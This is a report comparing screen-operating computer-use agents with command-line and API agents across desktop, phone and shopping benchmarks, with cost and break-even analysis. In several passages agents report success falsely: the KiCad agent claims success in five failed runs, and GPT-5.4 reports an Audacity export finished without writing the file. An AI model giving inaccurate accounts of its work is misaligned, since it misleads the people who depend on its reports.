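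According to the paper, the agents could generally click and write code well enough. Most of their serious errors came from forgetting requirements in the instruction, guessing when they should have asked the user, and submitting work without checking it, rather than from slips that could happen at any step. In a task about purchase orders, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and the agent carried on under the old ones, an error that more accurate clicking would not have prevented. The agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing errors.

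A few failures came from the agents' reliance on screenshots. On a travel site, an advertisement kept moving while the model decided what to do, so its close button was no longer where the screenshot showed it when the harness clicked. A person would handle this almost without thinking. Only 11% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were also easy for the agents.

*OSWorld 2.0* also tests more than the ability to operate a screen. Although GPT-5.5 received screenshots, 78% of its activity was writing code, calling APIs or changing files. Claude Opus 4.7 split its work about equally between those methods and the graphical interface.

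### Professional and unfamiliar programs

Office workers and engineers often use programs with crowded screens that are hard to understand without training. *ProSoftArena* has 436 tasks in 13 such programs, including Photoshop, AutoCAD and the mapping program ArcGIS. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, completed 45.9% of basic operations, such as changing an image's brightness, and 24.4% of full tasks within one program, such as drawing a badminton court to standard dimensions. It completed none of the tasks that involved several programs.

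These results are from January 2026, when the model was already eight months old. The zero is also an imprecise measure, because there were only ten tasks of that kind. A model with a 20% chance of success on each would still fail all ten about one time in nine.

Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* tested a newer model on KiCad, a program for designing electronic circuits. Engineers wrote 25 tasks that they could do in about 50 steps, and allowed the agent 150. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 24 of the tasks, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 attempted the other. Four attempts succeeded, and each changed a single component in an existing circuit. The agents had to build 16 circuits from scratch and got none of them right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 62.9% of OSWorld-Verified, so its general score was a poor guide to how well it would do in KiCad.

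Snorkel AI found several causes for the agent's failures. The agent would open the wrong KiCad editor and spend 25 to 70 responses getting back. It placed components one click at a time and usually ran out of steps before drawing the wires. It still failed in the two cases where the researchers allowed 500 steps. The agent declared success at the end of nine runs, but was wrong in five of them. In one of those five, it had calculated a resistor's value using a reference voltage of 1.24 volts, when the chip's actual reference was 0.808 volts. Better grounding could help the agent open the right editor, but it would not prevent that calculation error.

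*Gym-Anything* tests a stronger model on long tasks in many more programs. GPT-5.4 completed 27.5% of these tasks when it could take up to 2,000 steps with no limit on cost. With a limit of $5 per task, it completed 3.0%, so some low scores for agents reflect the budget as much as the model.

In *Running the Gauntlet*, Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents and non-expert people on 100 tasks in five less familiar web applications, including a video editor, a 3D modeller and a circuit designer. The people completed over 80% of the tasks and the best agent 19.1%, which suggests that agents' low scores in professional software aren't simply due to the work being hard for anyone without training. The researchers chose tasks that depend heavily on seeing motion, diagrams and three-dimensional shapes, so the result probably understates how well agents would do in a typical unfamiliar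 program. It is still strong evidence that people have a more general skill at operating a screen than the agents tested in June 2026.

An agent can also explore a program before it starts work. In *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored each program by itself, following one menu or button as far as it led before returning to try the next. It saved the procedures that worked and recorded the functions it could not operate, so that it could later stop early instead of retrying them. On long tasks, existing agents succeeded at most about 10% of the time, while the agent that had explored first succeeded about 30% of the time. This saves an engineer from writing a tool for each program, but the agent still has to prepare for each one separately, and part of the original promise of general agents was to avoid that.

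## What happens when both approaches get the same tasks

A model that fails to draw a circuit on the screen might also fail with commands, so developers can't tell from its on-screen score alone which interface to give it. They need results from both interfaces on the same tasks, but most published comparisons change several things besides the interface.

### What changes along with the interface

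Benchmarks for the two approaches often use different tasks. Those written for the screen consist of jobs that a person can do by clicking, so they rarely include a request to delete every file of one type from a crowded folder. People who want to show the strengths of the command line choose such jobs, and *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* used 45 of them for the phone tests in which command-line agents saved so many steps. On AndroidWorld, an existing benchmark of 116 phone tasks, the paper's highest-scoring command-line agent needed almost as many steps as its highest-scoring screen agent, 15.2 compared with 15.5.

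The starting state can also help one side. An agent that finds the right document already open has less to do than one that must search the disk for it. A verifier can favour an interface by accident too. The same researchers left out another benchmark, AndroidLab, because its verifier depends on what is on the phone's screen. An agent could complete the task correctly with commands and still fail the check because it never opened the relevant page.

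Even when both approaches get the same tasks and verifiers, they may use different models. On AndroidWorld, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% of the tasks by typing commands, while the best screen agent that the researchers ran, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, completed 69.3%. The researchers present the interface as the only intended difference, but Opus 4.7 is a leading general model and GUI-Owl is a 32-billion-parameter model trained for phones. Changing the model and harness among the command-line agents moved the score between 55.2% and 71.8%, a range of 16.6 points, compared with the 2.5 points between the best agents of each kind. The command-line agents also had four extra tools and a prompt with hand-written advice about Android. The results show that a coding agent can compete with phone specialists without any phone training, but they don't show that Opus 4.7 does better with commands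 than it would on the screen.

A little notation shows what is missing. Let *S*(*m*, *i*) be the score of model *m* with interface *i*, and suppose that a study compares model A on the screen with model B using commands. Then

*S*(A, screen) − *S*(B, commands) = [*S*(A, screen) − *S*(A, commands)] + [*S*(A, commands) − *S*(B, commands)]

When a study compares model A using one interface with model B using the other, the difference in their scores combines the effect of the interface on model A with the difference between the models. A study that reports only the combined difference can't separate the two effects, because that requires running model A with both interfaces.

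### The same 440 tasks on the screen and with commands

In June 2026, researchers at Yale, Nanyang Technological University and New York University Shanghai compared the two approaches using three models in *GUI vs. CLI*. Their benchmark has 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs, including the diagram editor draw.io, the sound editor Audacity, the design program FreeCAD, LibreOffice, Zoom and Chrome. For each task, both kinds of agent received the same instruction and starting state, and the same verifier examined the result. An agent passed only if its work satisfied every check.

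The researchers took most of their tasks from *OpenComputer*, whose instructions described what to click. They rewrote these to state only the desired result, removed tasks that made sense in only one interface, added others to restore the balance, and checked the final set by hand. Some traces of the original versions remain. For example, one Zoom task still names the entries to change in a settings file, although neither kind of agent was allowed to edit the file directly.

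Screen agents could only click, drag, scroll and type, and could not open a terminal, even by clicking. Command-line agents had to use CLI-Anything, an open-source project that provides a skill layer for each program. They could use the shell to find and run CLI-Anything's commands and to inspect files, but not to edit files directly. The researchers stated these limits in the agents' prompts and relied on the agents to follow them.

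| Model | Screen: tasks passed | Screen: average time | Commands: tasks passed | Commands: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 456 seconds | 24.3% | 254 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 346 seconds | 24.3% | 249 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 245 seconds | 25.2% | 209 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | – | 48.2% | 188 seconds |

The paper's headline comparison is between the best agent of each kind: GPT-5.4 on the screen at 59.1% and GPT-5.5 with commands at 48.2%. This gap of 10.9 points understates how much the interface mattered to GPT-5.4, whose own scores differ by 34.8 points. GPT-5.5 used the commands much better than GPT-5.4 did, by 23.9 points, and this hid most of the difference:

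59.1 − 48.2 = (59.1 − 24.3) + (24.3 − 48.2) = 34.8 − 23.9 = 10.9

All three models tested on both interfaces passed about twice as many tasks using the screen as using the command line. But the harness changed along with the interface, because the command-line agents ran inside Codex or Claude Code, which have their own instructions. *MCPWorld* (2025) used a stricter design that changed only the toolset, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one harness with screen tools, MCP tools or both.

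Attempts with commands were faster, but many failed. Dividing the average time per attempt by the success rate gives a rough time for each task that an agent gets right. For GPT-5.4, this is about 13 minutes on the screen and 17 with commands. The two Claude models also took less time per success on the screen. GPT-5.5 with commands needed only 6.5 minutes, so whether commands saved time per success depended on how well the model could use them.

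### Where each interface failed

One draw.io task asked for a diagram of a computer system with four named pages, each containing labelled shapes. Every command-line agent completed it, because the skill layer had commands for creating and renaming a page, adding a labelled shape and connecting two shapes. The screen agents all failed, because they had to place and label the shapes one by one with the mouse. In the runs the researchers describe, they reached the step limit with most of the diagram still missing.

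In another draw.io task, the agent had to draw 12 components and at least nine connections. The verifier checks the diagram's structure: which shapes exist, what their labels are and which ones the arrows connect. An agent can specify these directly with commands, which helps explain why GPT-5.5 with commands passed more of the visual design tasks than any screen agent.

An Audacity task had the opposite result. The agent had to add four chapter labels, such as "Intro" and "Outro", to an audiobook and save the project. Every screen agent did this through Audacity's ordinary menus, but every command-line agent failed because the skill layer had no reliable way to write the labels into the saved project.

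To see how common such problems were, the researchers reviewed 80 failed runs by GPT-5.5 using commands and 80 by GPT-5.4 using the screen, and identified the main cause of each failure. They attributed 93.8% of the command-line failures to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. In one FreeCAD task, for example, the agent had to relabel four objects. It found the right tool, but the tool tried to read the FreeCAD file as a different format and crashed.

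Other command-line failures came from details that a graphical program fills in automatically. In one task, an agent had to add a sphere to a FreeCAD document and change its label to "Planet". FreeCAD gives every object an internal name as well as a label, and a sphere added through the menu gets the internal name "Sphere". The agent used "Planet" for both. The verifier looked for an object with the internal name "Sphere", found none and marked the task as failed, although the instruction did not mention internal names. The same verifier checked both interfaces, but it was not neutral here because it relied on a default that only the graphical interface supplied.

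The researchers attributed 61.3% of the on-screen agents' failures to mistakes in carrying out a procedure, such as doing steps in the wrong order or missing a confirmation. In the other 38.7%, the agent could not find the right menu or setting. Some runs ended with a mistake the agent hadn't checked for. In one, GPT-5.4 created three labels in Audacity at the right times, opened a dialog to export them and reported the task finished without having written the file.

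### Repairing the commands

To measure how much of the work the original commands could do, the researchers listed every check the verifiers could make and had Codex, running GPT-5.5, compare each one with the commands' code. The commands could reliably produce the required result for only 37.6% of the checks. GPT-5.5 could still pass 48.2% of the tasks because each task uses only some of a program's checks, and a command too limited to satisfy a check in general may be enough for a particular task.

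Codex then wrote or repaired commands for the other checks, tested them against the verifiers and updated the documentation. With the repaired commands, GPT-5.5 passed 69.3% of the tasks, up from 48.2%, and its average time fell to 163 seconds. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of work | Tasks | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.5, original commands | GPT-5.5, repaired commands |
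|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 51 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Technical and 3D design | 49 | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Documents | 39 | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
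| Presentations | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Communication | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Game development | 19 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Web | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All tasks | 440 | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Repairing the commands turned a deficit of 48 tasks into a lead of 45. Most of the gain came in applications where the original commands had been worst, such as the note-taking program Obsidian and the reference manager Zotero. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on documents and spreadsheets after the repair, but only by five tasks, which could be chance. The web result is less likely to be chance, because even with commands that covered every check, GPT-5.5 passed only six of the 17 Chrome tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 15 using the screen.

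The researchers describe 69.3% as an upper bound rather than a score to expect in ordinary use. Codex knew what the verifiers would check when it repaired the commands, whereas a company that builds commands for its staff has to guess what they will ask for. The repaired commands might not help with new tasks in the same programs. Even with complete coverage, GPT-5.5 still failed 135 tasks. An agent has to choose the right commands and combine them correctly, and a stronger model might do this better.

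The ban on editing files directly is another limit, and it probably held the command-line agents back. An ordinary coding agent that found no command for relabelling FreeCAD objects could write a short program to do it. The researchers barred this so that they could measure the value of the commands without also measuring the ability to write code. Their result therefore applies to agents confined to a skill layer, not to Codex or Claude Code working without the restriction.

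In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) tested agents on 368 tasks in eight desktop programs, including FreeCAD, LibreOffice Writer and the map program QGIS. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on 17.4% of the tasks with CLI-Anything and on 68.5% when it wrote code for each program's software development kit (SDK), the functions that the program's makers supply for programmers. With commands that Wu and colleagues generated from the running programs, it succeeded on 72.3%. Adding some higher-level commands for common goals raised this to 74.5%.

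They had a reason to make CLI-Anything look bad, since their own system competes with it, and their tasks differ from the 440 in *GUI vs. CLI*. But the difference of more than 50 points between two text interfaces is larger than any difference between using the screen and using commands in the matched tests, so "the command line" is too broad a description of what an agent has been given.

The same researchers also kept the tasks and agent constant while changing the version of the program. They tested six programs with two models, and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. In all 12 combinations of program and model, agents solved more tasks with the newest version than with the oldest. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, solved 33% of the QGIS tasks with version 3.10 and 65% with version 3.44. To colour a map of countries by income in equal steps, an agent using the old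 version had to define 11 ranges through a long series of poorly documented calls, and it failed after 33 turns. The new version has one function that creates all the ranges from a single width, and the agent finished in 11 turns.

QGIS's developers had not made these changes for language models, but clearer descriptions and functions closer to users' goals still helped agents. Wu and colleagues find that an agent without a screen also needs to be able to read back what it has changed, which none of the versions supported well. Their own system therefore pairs each command that sets a property with one that reads it.

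### Giving the screen agent instructions

Repairing the commands gave GPT-5.5 help that the screen agents never had. In the nearest equivalent for the screen, *GUI vs. CLI* tested step-by-step instructions by adding them to 176 tasks that depend mainly on following a procedure in a program.

One of these tasks was to create three empty Audacity tracks named "Drums", "Bass" and "Synth", in that order. The ordinary instruction gave only that goal, while the longer one also covered which menu to open, where a new track would appear (at the bottom of the list), how to rename it and which keys to press to save.

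GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task. Its average score with partial credit rose from 74.0% to 75.8%, and its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. The instructions reduced the time the agent spent exploring but hardly affected how often it succeeded.

This result is hard to reconcile with the error count. If most of GPT-5.4's failures on the screen came from getting a procedure wrong, spelling out the procedure should have prevented more of them. GPT-5.4 apparently needed no instructions for many of the procedures and failed while carrying them out, by clicking the wrong control or losing track of its earlier steps. The researchers acknowledge that their error categories overlap and only roughly indicate the causes. The contrast with the repaired commands still matters to someone deciding how to spend a week of engineering time, although those repairs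 drew on the verifiers and the written instructions added no new functions.

### Four ways to shop

Websites allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can build one shop with several interfaces. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, set up four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers between them. Agents had to find particular products, suggest substitutes or compatible parts, compare prices, fill a basket and check out. The benchmark has 91 tasks, and four models attempted them through each of four interfaces:

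- A browsing agent used the shops' ordinary pages, clicking links and filling in forms.
- A retrieval agent searched an index of text that a program had already collected from all four shops. It used separate functions for the basket and checkout.
- An MCP agent called each shop's own tools for searching and buying. The four shops named their tools and arranged their results differently.
- An NLWeb agent sent each shop a question in ordinary language and received results in one common format.

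The browsing agent read each page's accessibility tree, without screenshots, so it was not a computer-use agent as this report uses the term. The researchers had turned screenshots off because adding them had lowered the scores in earlier tests. The experiment therefore compares web pages made for people, read as text, with interfaces that return more selective text. It does not test whether a model can recognise a button or click in the right place.

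Many tasks have several correct products, so the researchers used the F1 score, which gives partial credit. If *P* is the share of the agent's answers that are correct and *R* is the share of the correct products that it found, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose that five offers are correct and the agent returns four, of which three are right. Then *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. The stricter completion rate gives this answer no credit, because the list isn't exactly right. The averages for the four models were:

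| Interface | Completion rate | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| Retrieval | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

The three alternatives averaged an F1 of 0.76, nine points above browsing, and took about a fifth of the time. A second table in the paper averages the runs differently and gives browsing 225,090 tokens and 281 seconds, but the overall conclusion is the same. Browsing averaged 23 steps per task, and every new page added text for the model to process. None of the agents reused recently processed text at a discount, which would have reduced costs, probably most for browsing.

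The nine points were not spread evenly over the tasks:

| Type of task | Browsing | Retrieval | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a specific product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Finding a product from a vague request | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Finding the cheapest suitable product | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Filling the basket and checking out | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

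The browsing agent did clearly worse when the request was exact or it had to buy something, but it scored about the same as the MCP and NLWeb agents on vague requests and searches for the cheapest product. On vague requests, GPT-5 scored higher by browsing (0.78) than through MCP (0.65). Deciding whether a keyboard suits someone who works away from home takes judgement, which a structured list of keyboards doesn't provide. In the errors Steiner and colleagues examined from two models, the MCP and NLWeb agents included unsuitable products more often than they missed suitable ones.

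The checkout results also varied a lot by model. GPT-4.1 scored a perfect 1.00 by browsing, higher than through any other interface, while GPT-5 scored 0.64 by browsing and 0.98 through each of the other interfaces. Evidently some models, but not all, could use a shop's forms without a special interface.

Part of the advantage may come from the search engine rather than the interface. The browsing agent had to type words into each shop's ordinary search box, while the other three agents used a newer kind of search that matches queries to product descriptions by meaning. If the shops' search boxes had used this search too, the browsing agent might have found more of the right products. It would still have had to load and read the pages, so the other agents' savings in tokens and time are more clearly due to the interface.

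The results also bear on the argument by Lù and colleagues that agents need common actions across websites. Agents used about half as many tokens with NLWeb's common format as with MCP, where each shop had its own format. Yet the F1 scores were almost identical, so the models could use four different sets of tools.

### When both interfaces offer the same operations

In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck removed the problem of missing commands by building the software themselves. They entered a computer-use agent in four competitions at workshops of the European Conference on Computer Vision. Competitors usually build specialized models for such contests. For each competition, Aggarwal and Welleck built a program with a picture of the scene and on-screen controls, which Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash operated by mouse and keyboard. The agent's design and main prompt stayed the same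 in all four.

The agent came sixth in VLNVerse, where it had to walk through a simulated building to a place described in words, and third in DialNav, where it could ask a guide for directions. It came first in OpenSUN3D, where it marked the part of a 3D scan that a person would use for some action, such as a drawer handle, and second in MeViSv2-Text, where it marked the objects in a video that fit a description.

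They then ran an agent with a text API on some of each competition's validation tasks, which organisers provide for testing before the final contest. The API offered the same operations as the screen, and both agents used the same model. Scores are out of 100, but each competition measures something different.

| Competition | API | Screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | 83.9 | 85.2 | Screen ahead by 1.3 |
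| DialNav | 67.4 | 63.4 | API ahead by 4.0 |
| OpenSUN3D | 26.7 | 28.1 | Screen ahead by 1.4 |
| MeViSv2-Text | 95.8 | 94.6 | API ahead by 1.2 |

Neither interface had a consistent advantage. Aggarwal and Welleck expect a capable enough agent to perform equally well with either, though perhaps not at the same cost. They also cite the shrinking gap in *Programming with Pixels*, which came almost entirely from two visual tasks.

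The competition results are good evidence that pointing and clicking doesn't have to make a current model less successful. They are weaker evidence for having models use existing software, because all of these programs were new. The researchers designed each screen for one job, with controls for the operations that job required, and the agent received instructions for the software. In Photoshop or KiCad, an agent has to find the functions it needs among hundreds that it doesn't, on a screen that wasn't designed for it.

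An API may also offer little advantage on these tasks. The model has to find a drawer handle visually before marking it, whether it clicks on the point or sends the position as text. But in a spreadsheet, a command can change 500 cells without the model looking at them. Results from visual tasks are therefore a poor guide to office work with structured data.

### Why the results differ

In some studies, agents that worked through the screen did much better than agents that used text interfaces, and in others they did clearly worse. The text interfaces differed greatly from study to study.

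| Comparison | Same models on both sides? | What the text interface offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GUI vs. CLI*, three models | Yes | An incomplete set of commands, with no file editing | Screen ahead by 24 to 35 points |
| *GUI vs. CLI*, repaired commands | No | Commands that covered every check | Commands ahead by 10 points |
| *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, AndroidWorld | No | An open shell with four added tools | Commands ahead by 2.5 points |
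| Steiner and colleagues | Yes | Search and purchase functions for these shops | Text interfaces ahead by 9 points of F1 |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Yes | The same operations as the screen | Within 4 points either way |

The widest differences come from how complete the text interface was. Commands did badly when they covered 37.6% of the checks, and well when engineers or a coding agent had supplied what the tasks needed. Bechard and colleagues' results on office platforms fit this pattern, as terminal agents with access to a whole API did far better than agents with a narrow set of tools.

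Permission to write code also matters. When no ready-made command existed, the shell agents on phones could read and change an app's database, while the desktop agents in *GUI vs. CLI* had to give up. Even an open shell has limits. With human help, the phone researchers found command-line solutions for 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks. The other 13 involved tasks such as copying figures from a photographed receipt, drawing by hand or taking a picture.

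The screens differed at least as much as the commands. Four purpose-built programs, a phone, an online shop read as text and a professional design program make very different demands on an agent, and a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on another. The length of the task also matters, since a command that creates a labelled shape saves much more work when a diagram has 12 shapes than when it has one.

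Finally, models differ in how well they use commands they have not seen before. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had the same original commands for the 440 tasks, yet GPT-5.5 passed twice as many. On documents, GPT-5.5 succeeded 64.1% of the time, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.4. Missing commands can't explain that difference, so GPT-5.4's 35-point deficit with commands must come partly from how it used them. The review of failed runs could not show this because it covered only GPT-5.5's failures with commands. GPT-5.5 never attempted the tasks on the screen, so it is unclear whether its gap is smaller.

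## When building a tool is worth its cost

Codex's repairs raised GPT-5.5's success on the 440 desktop tasks by 21 points, but work like that costs money before an agent can benefit. A custom tool costs money once to build and smaller amounts later to maintain. A computer-use agent needs no new tool, but each run usually costs more because the model processes a series of screenshots. Which one is cheaper depends on how often people need the job done.

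Let *c* be the cost of one attempt and *p* the chance that it succeeds. Suppose that someone notices every failure, that failures do no harm, and that the agent tries again until it succeeds. It then needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a completed task costs *c*/*p*. If the tool costs *B* to build, it pays for itself after *N* completed tasks, where

*N* = *B* / (*c*ₛ/*p*ₛ − *c*ₜ/*p*ₜ)

Suppose a screen agent costs $0.60 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, so each completed task costs $1.00. With a tool, an attempt costs $0.14 and succeeds 70% of the time, so each completed task costs $0.20. The tool saves $0.80 per completed task and would recover a build cost of $2,000 after 2,500 tasks. An office that does the job 50 times a week would break even in about a year, while someone who does it once a week would need 48 years. If the build cost fell to $100, the tool would break even after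 125 tasks.

The break-even point can depend heavily on the choice of model. On the office platforms that Bechard and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $4.56 per completed task in the browser and $0.77 in the terminal. At a saving of $3.79 per task, $2,000 of development would pay off after about 530 tasks. With GPT-5.4, which was much cheaper to run in the browser, it would take about 6,100 tasks.

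A tool that needs maintenance pays off only above a certain number of tasks a month. If the illustrative tool costs $100 a month to maintain, an office that completes 500 tasks a month still saves $300 and recovers its $2,000 in just under seven months instead of five. At 125 tasks a month, maintenance uses up the whole saving, so the tool would never pay off even if it cost nothing to build.

### Retries and unnoticed failures

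Retrying helps less than the formula implies. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, with the model working through the screen. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. A single attempt succeeded 87.2% of the time, and allowing five attempts raised the success rate only to 88.0%. An agent that kept retrying the six failed tasks would probably spend money without finishing them.

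Retries may help more with other models. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) reports that when the agent could retry, Claude 4.6 models eventually succeeded as often with medium reasoning effort as with high, and used about half as many output tokens. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before acting.

When retries don't help, a person has to finish the job. If that costs *h*, the average cost of a task is

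*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

With *h* at $5, the illustrative screen agent costs $2.60 per task and the tool costs $1.64. The saving rises to $0.96, and more than half of it comes from the tool's higher success rate. But if the tool succeeded only half the time, its average cost would be $2.64 per task, and it would never recover the cost of building it, even though each attempt costs less than a quarter as much as a screen attempt.

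Unnoticed failures can matter even more. Let *u* be the chance that an attempt fails without anyone noticing, and *L* the resulting loss. If the agent can retry the failures it does notice, a correctly completed task costs

(*c* + *uL*)/*p*

If each unnoticed mistake costs $20, and 2% of screen attempts and 5% of tool attempts end in one, the costs become $1.67 for the screen and $1.63 for the tool. Break-even then moves from 2,500 tasks to 52,500. Either interface could have the higher rate of unnoticed mistakes, since false reports of success occurred both with ServiceNow's API and when GPT-5.4 used Audacity through the screen.

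### What a screen agent costs per run

Prices for screen agents now differ so much that any single figure is misleading. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues timed 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort on 50 OSWorld tasks that they had selected to reproduce models' scores on a larger set. They also tested 21 combinations on 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0. They measured time from when the agent received its instruction until it finished or reached a limit. The scores include partial credit.

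| Model and reasoning effort | OSWorld score | Time | Cost | OSWorld 2.0 score | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 seconds | $0.53 | 68.2% | 15 minutes | $6.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 seconds | $0.22 | 59.9% | 34 minutes | $2.91 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 seconds | $0.11 | 35.3% | 23 minutes | $1.88 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 seconds | $0.39 | 52.1% | 23 minutes | $10.01 |
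| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 seconds | $0.50 | 28.5% | 80 minutes | $5.63 |

On the short tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort costs about $0.12 per completed task, so even a tool that was free to run would need about 17,000 tasks to recover $2,000. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra costs at least $9 per completed task, so a tool that was free to run could recover the same amount in little more than 200 tasks. Long, frequent jobs are therefore the best candidates for a tool, although a tool for a long job will probably cost more to build.

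Long tasks are expensive partly because the harness resends the history with every request. If each step adds *a* tokens and the harness keeps them all, then *n* steps require the model to process

*a* + 2*a* + … + *na* = *an*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. A task with ten times as many steps can therefore need almost 100 times as many tokens. *OSWorld 2.0* gives its average as more than 250 agent steps, compared with fewer than 30 for the original. In practice, harnesses drop old screenshots and providers discount repeated text. GPT-6 Astra sent about seven times as many batches of actions on the newer benchmark and cost 12 times as much, which is well short of the worst case.

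Agents were far slower in 2025. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2 with GPT-4.1 and GTA1 with OpenAI's o3 on 39 OSWorld tasks. One agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds. When GTA1 had to make Bing a browser's default search engine, its planning model chose the right action, but its grounding model kept clicking in the wrong area. A single loop of 18 steps took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. The paper gives GTA1's average cost as $2.43 per task, but its table of token costs adds up to about $307 for the 39 tasks, or nearly $8 each.

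Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each of the 369 original tasks. They conclude that the best of 16 agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These figures come from dividing an agent's success rate by an efficiency score that also penalises long failures, so they probably overstate the wasted steps in successful runs. By September 2026, the fastest accurate agents averaged about 90 seconds on the 50 selected tasks. People had taken a median of 112 seconds on the full original set.

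A company can often reduce this cost, or save time, without building a tool. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium cut the average time from 492 to 268 seconds and the cost from $1.40 to $0.59, while the score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, the model kept repeating actions that had failed. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort took 127 seconds when it could request several actions at once and 183 seconds when it had to request them one at a time, with the same score.

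Getting screenshots sooner did not help in the same way. When Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from seconds to milliseconds, GPT-6 Astra took 99 seconds instead of 90. Screenshots now arrived before menus and dialogs had opened, so the agent had to request more of them.

### Replaying a learned routine

An agent can also save money on repeated jobs by keeping a record of how it did them. In Li's *PreAct* (2026), a language model turns the agent's first successful run into a small program. Before each action, the program checks that the screen shows the expected content, such as a box labelled "First name". Names and phone numbers are left as blanks to fill in, so a program made for one contact works for others. No model has to run during a successful replay. If a check fails, the ordinary agent takes over from the current screen.

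Li used Gemini 3 Flash to operate a phone and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for desktop programs and websites. On the websites, replaying a saved routine was 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the task again. Preparing and checking a routine added 162% to the time of the original run on the phone and 217% on the desktop. A replay can't save more than the time of one ordinary run, so by these figures it takes at least two repeats on the phone and three on the desktop to recover the added time, although Li says the first repeat is enough.

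It is hard to tell whether a routine works. One recorded routine filled in the contact form and pressed Save without creating a contact. To catch such cases, PreAct resets the software, replays each new routine and runs the benchmark's verifier to check whether the task is done. The agent solved an average of 1.2 more of the 15 phone tasks on its second pass with this check, but 1.4 fewer without it, because it reused routines that finished without achieving anything.

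A company would have trouble copying this safeguard because it would have to write its own verifier, and it can't test a payment routine by paying the same bill twice. The routines also suited some jobs much better than others. On 12 website tasks that asked for information, the check rejected about 83% of the routines. Li then let the agent start from scratch whenever no routine had passed. With that change, the agent matched the success rate of a simpler system that replays recorded actions without checking them, but it did not save tokens compared with that system.

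### Models that make the tools

PreAct's routines still operate the screen. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AXIS*, go further and have a model replace the clicks with API calls where it can. Their system learned to use Microsoft Word in three stages:

1. An agent works through Word's help pages, or makes up its own exercises, and records what it does.
2. Other agents pick out useful sequences, turn them into functions and consult Word's documentation to replace clicks with API calls.
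3. A program checks the form of each function. A model then tries it with different inputs, and an evaluator inspects the resulting document.

AXIS started with six basic actions and 347 sample files and produced 73 functions, some of which call others. The researchers compared it with UFO, Microsoft's Windows agent, on 50 Word tasks. Both used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| | UFO | AXIS |
|---|---|---|
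| Tasks completed | 52% | 84% |
| Average time | 59.5 seconds | 29.9 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Average cost | $0.40 | $0.20 |

The cost per completed task works out to about $0.77 for UFO and $0.24 for AXIS. If exploring Word to create the functions had cost $1,000, the savings would cover that after about 1,900 completed tasks. AXIS still used the screen for 48 of its 87 actions. Its advantage might be smaller in other programs, because Word has unusually thorough API documentation, and smaller today, because newer models are much better than GPT-4o at operating a screen.

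*CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026), the source of the skill layer in *GUI vs. CLI*, describes a procedure that is meant for a wider range of software. The builder first looks beneath the program's graphical interface for its file format, scripting functions and existing commands, then writes commands that inspect a project before adding ones that change it. The real program must still produce the final output. The image editor GIMP, for instance, runs without its window, and the command reports an error if no file appears.

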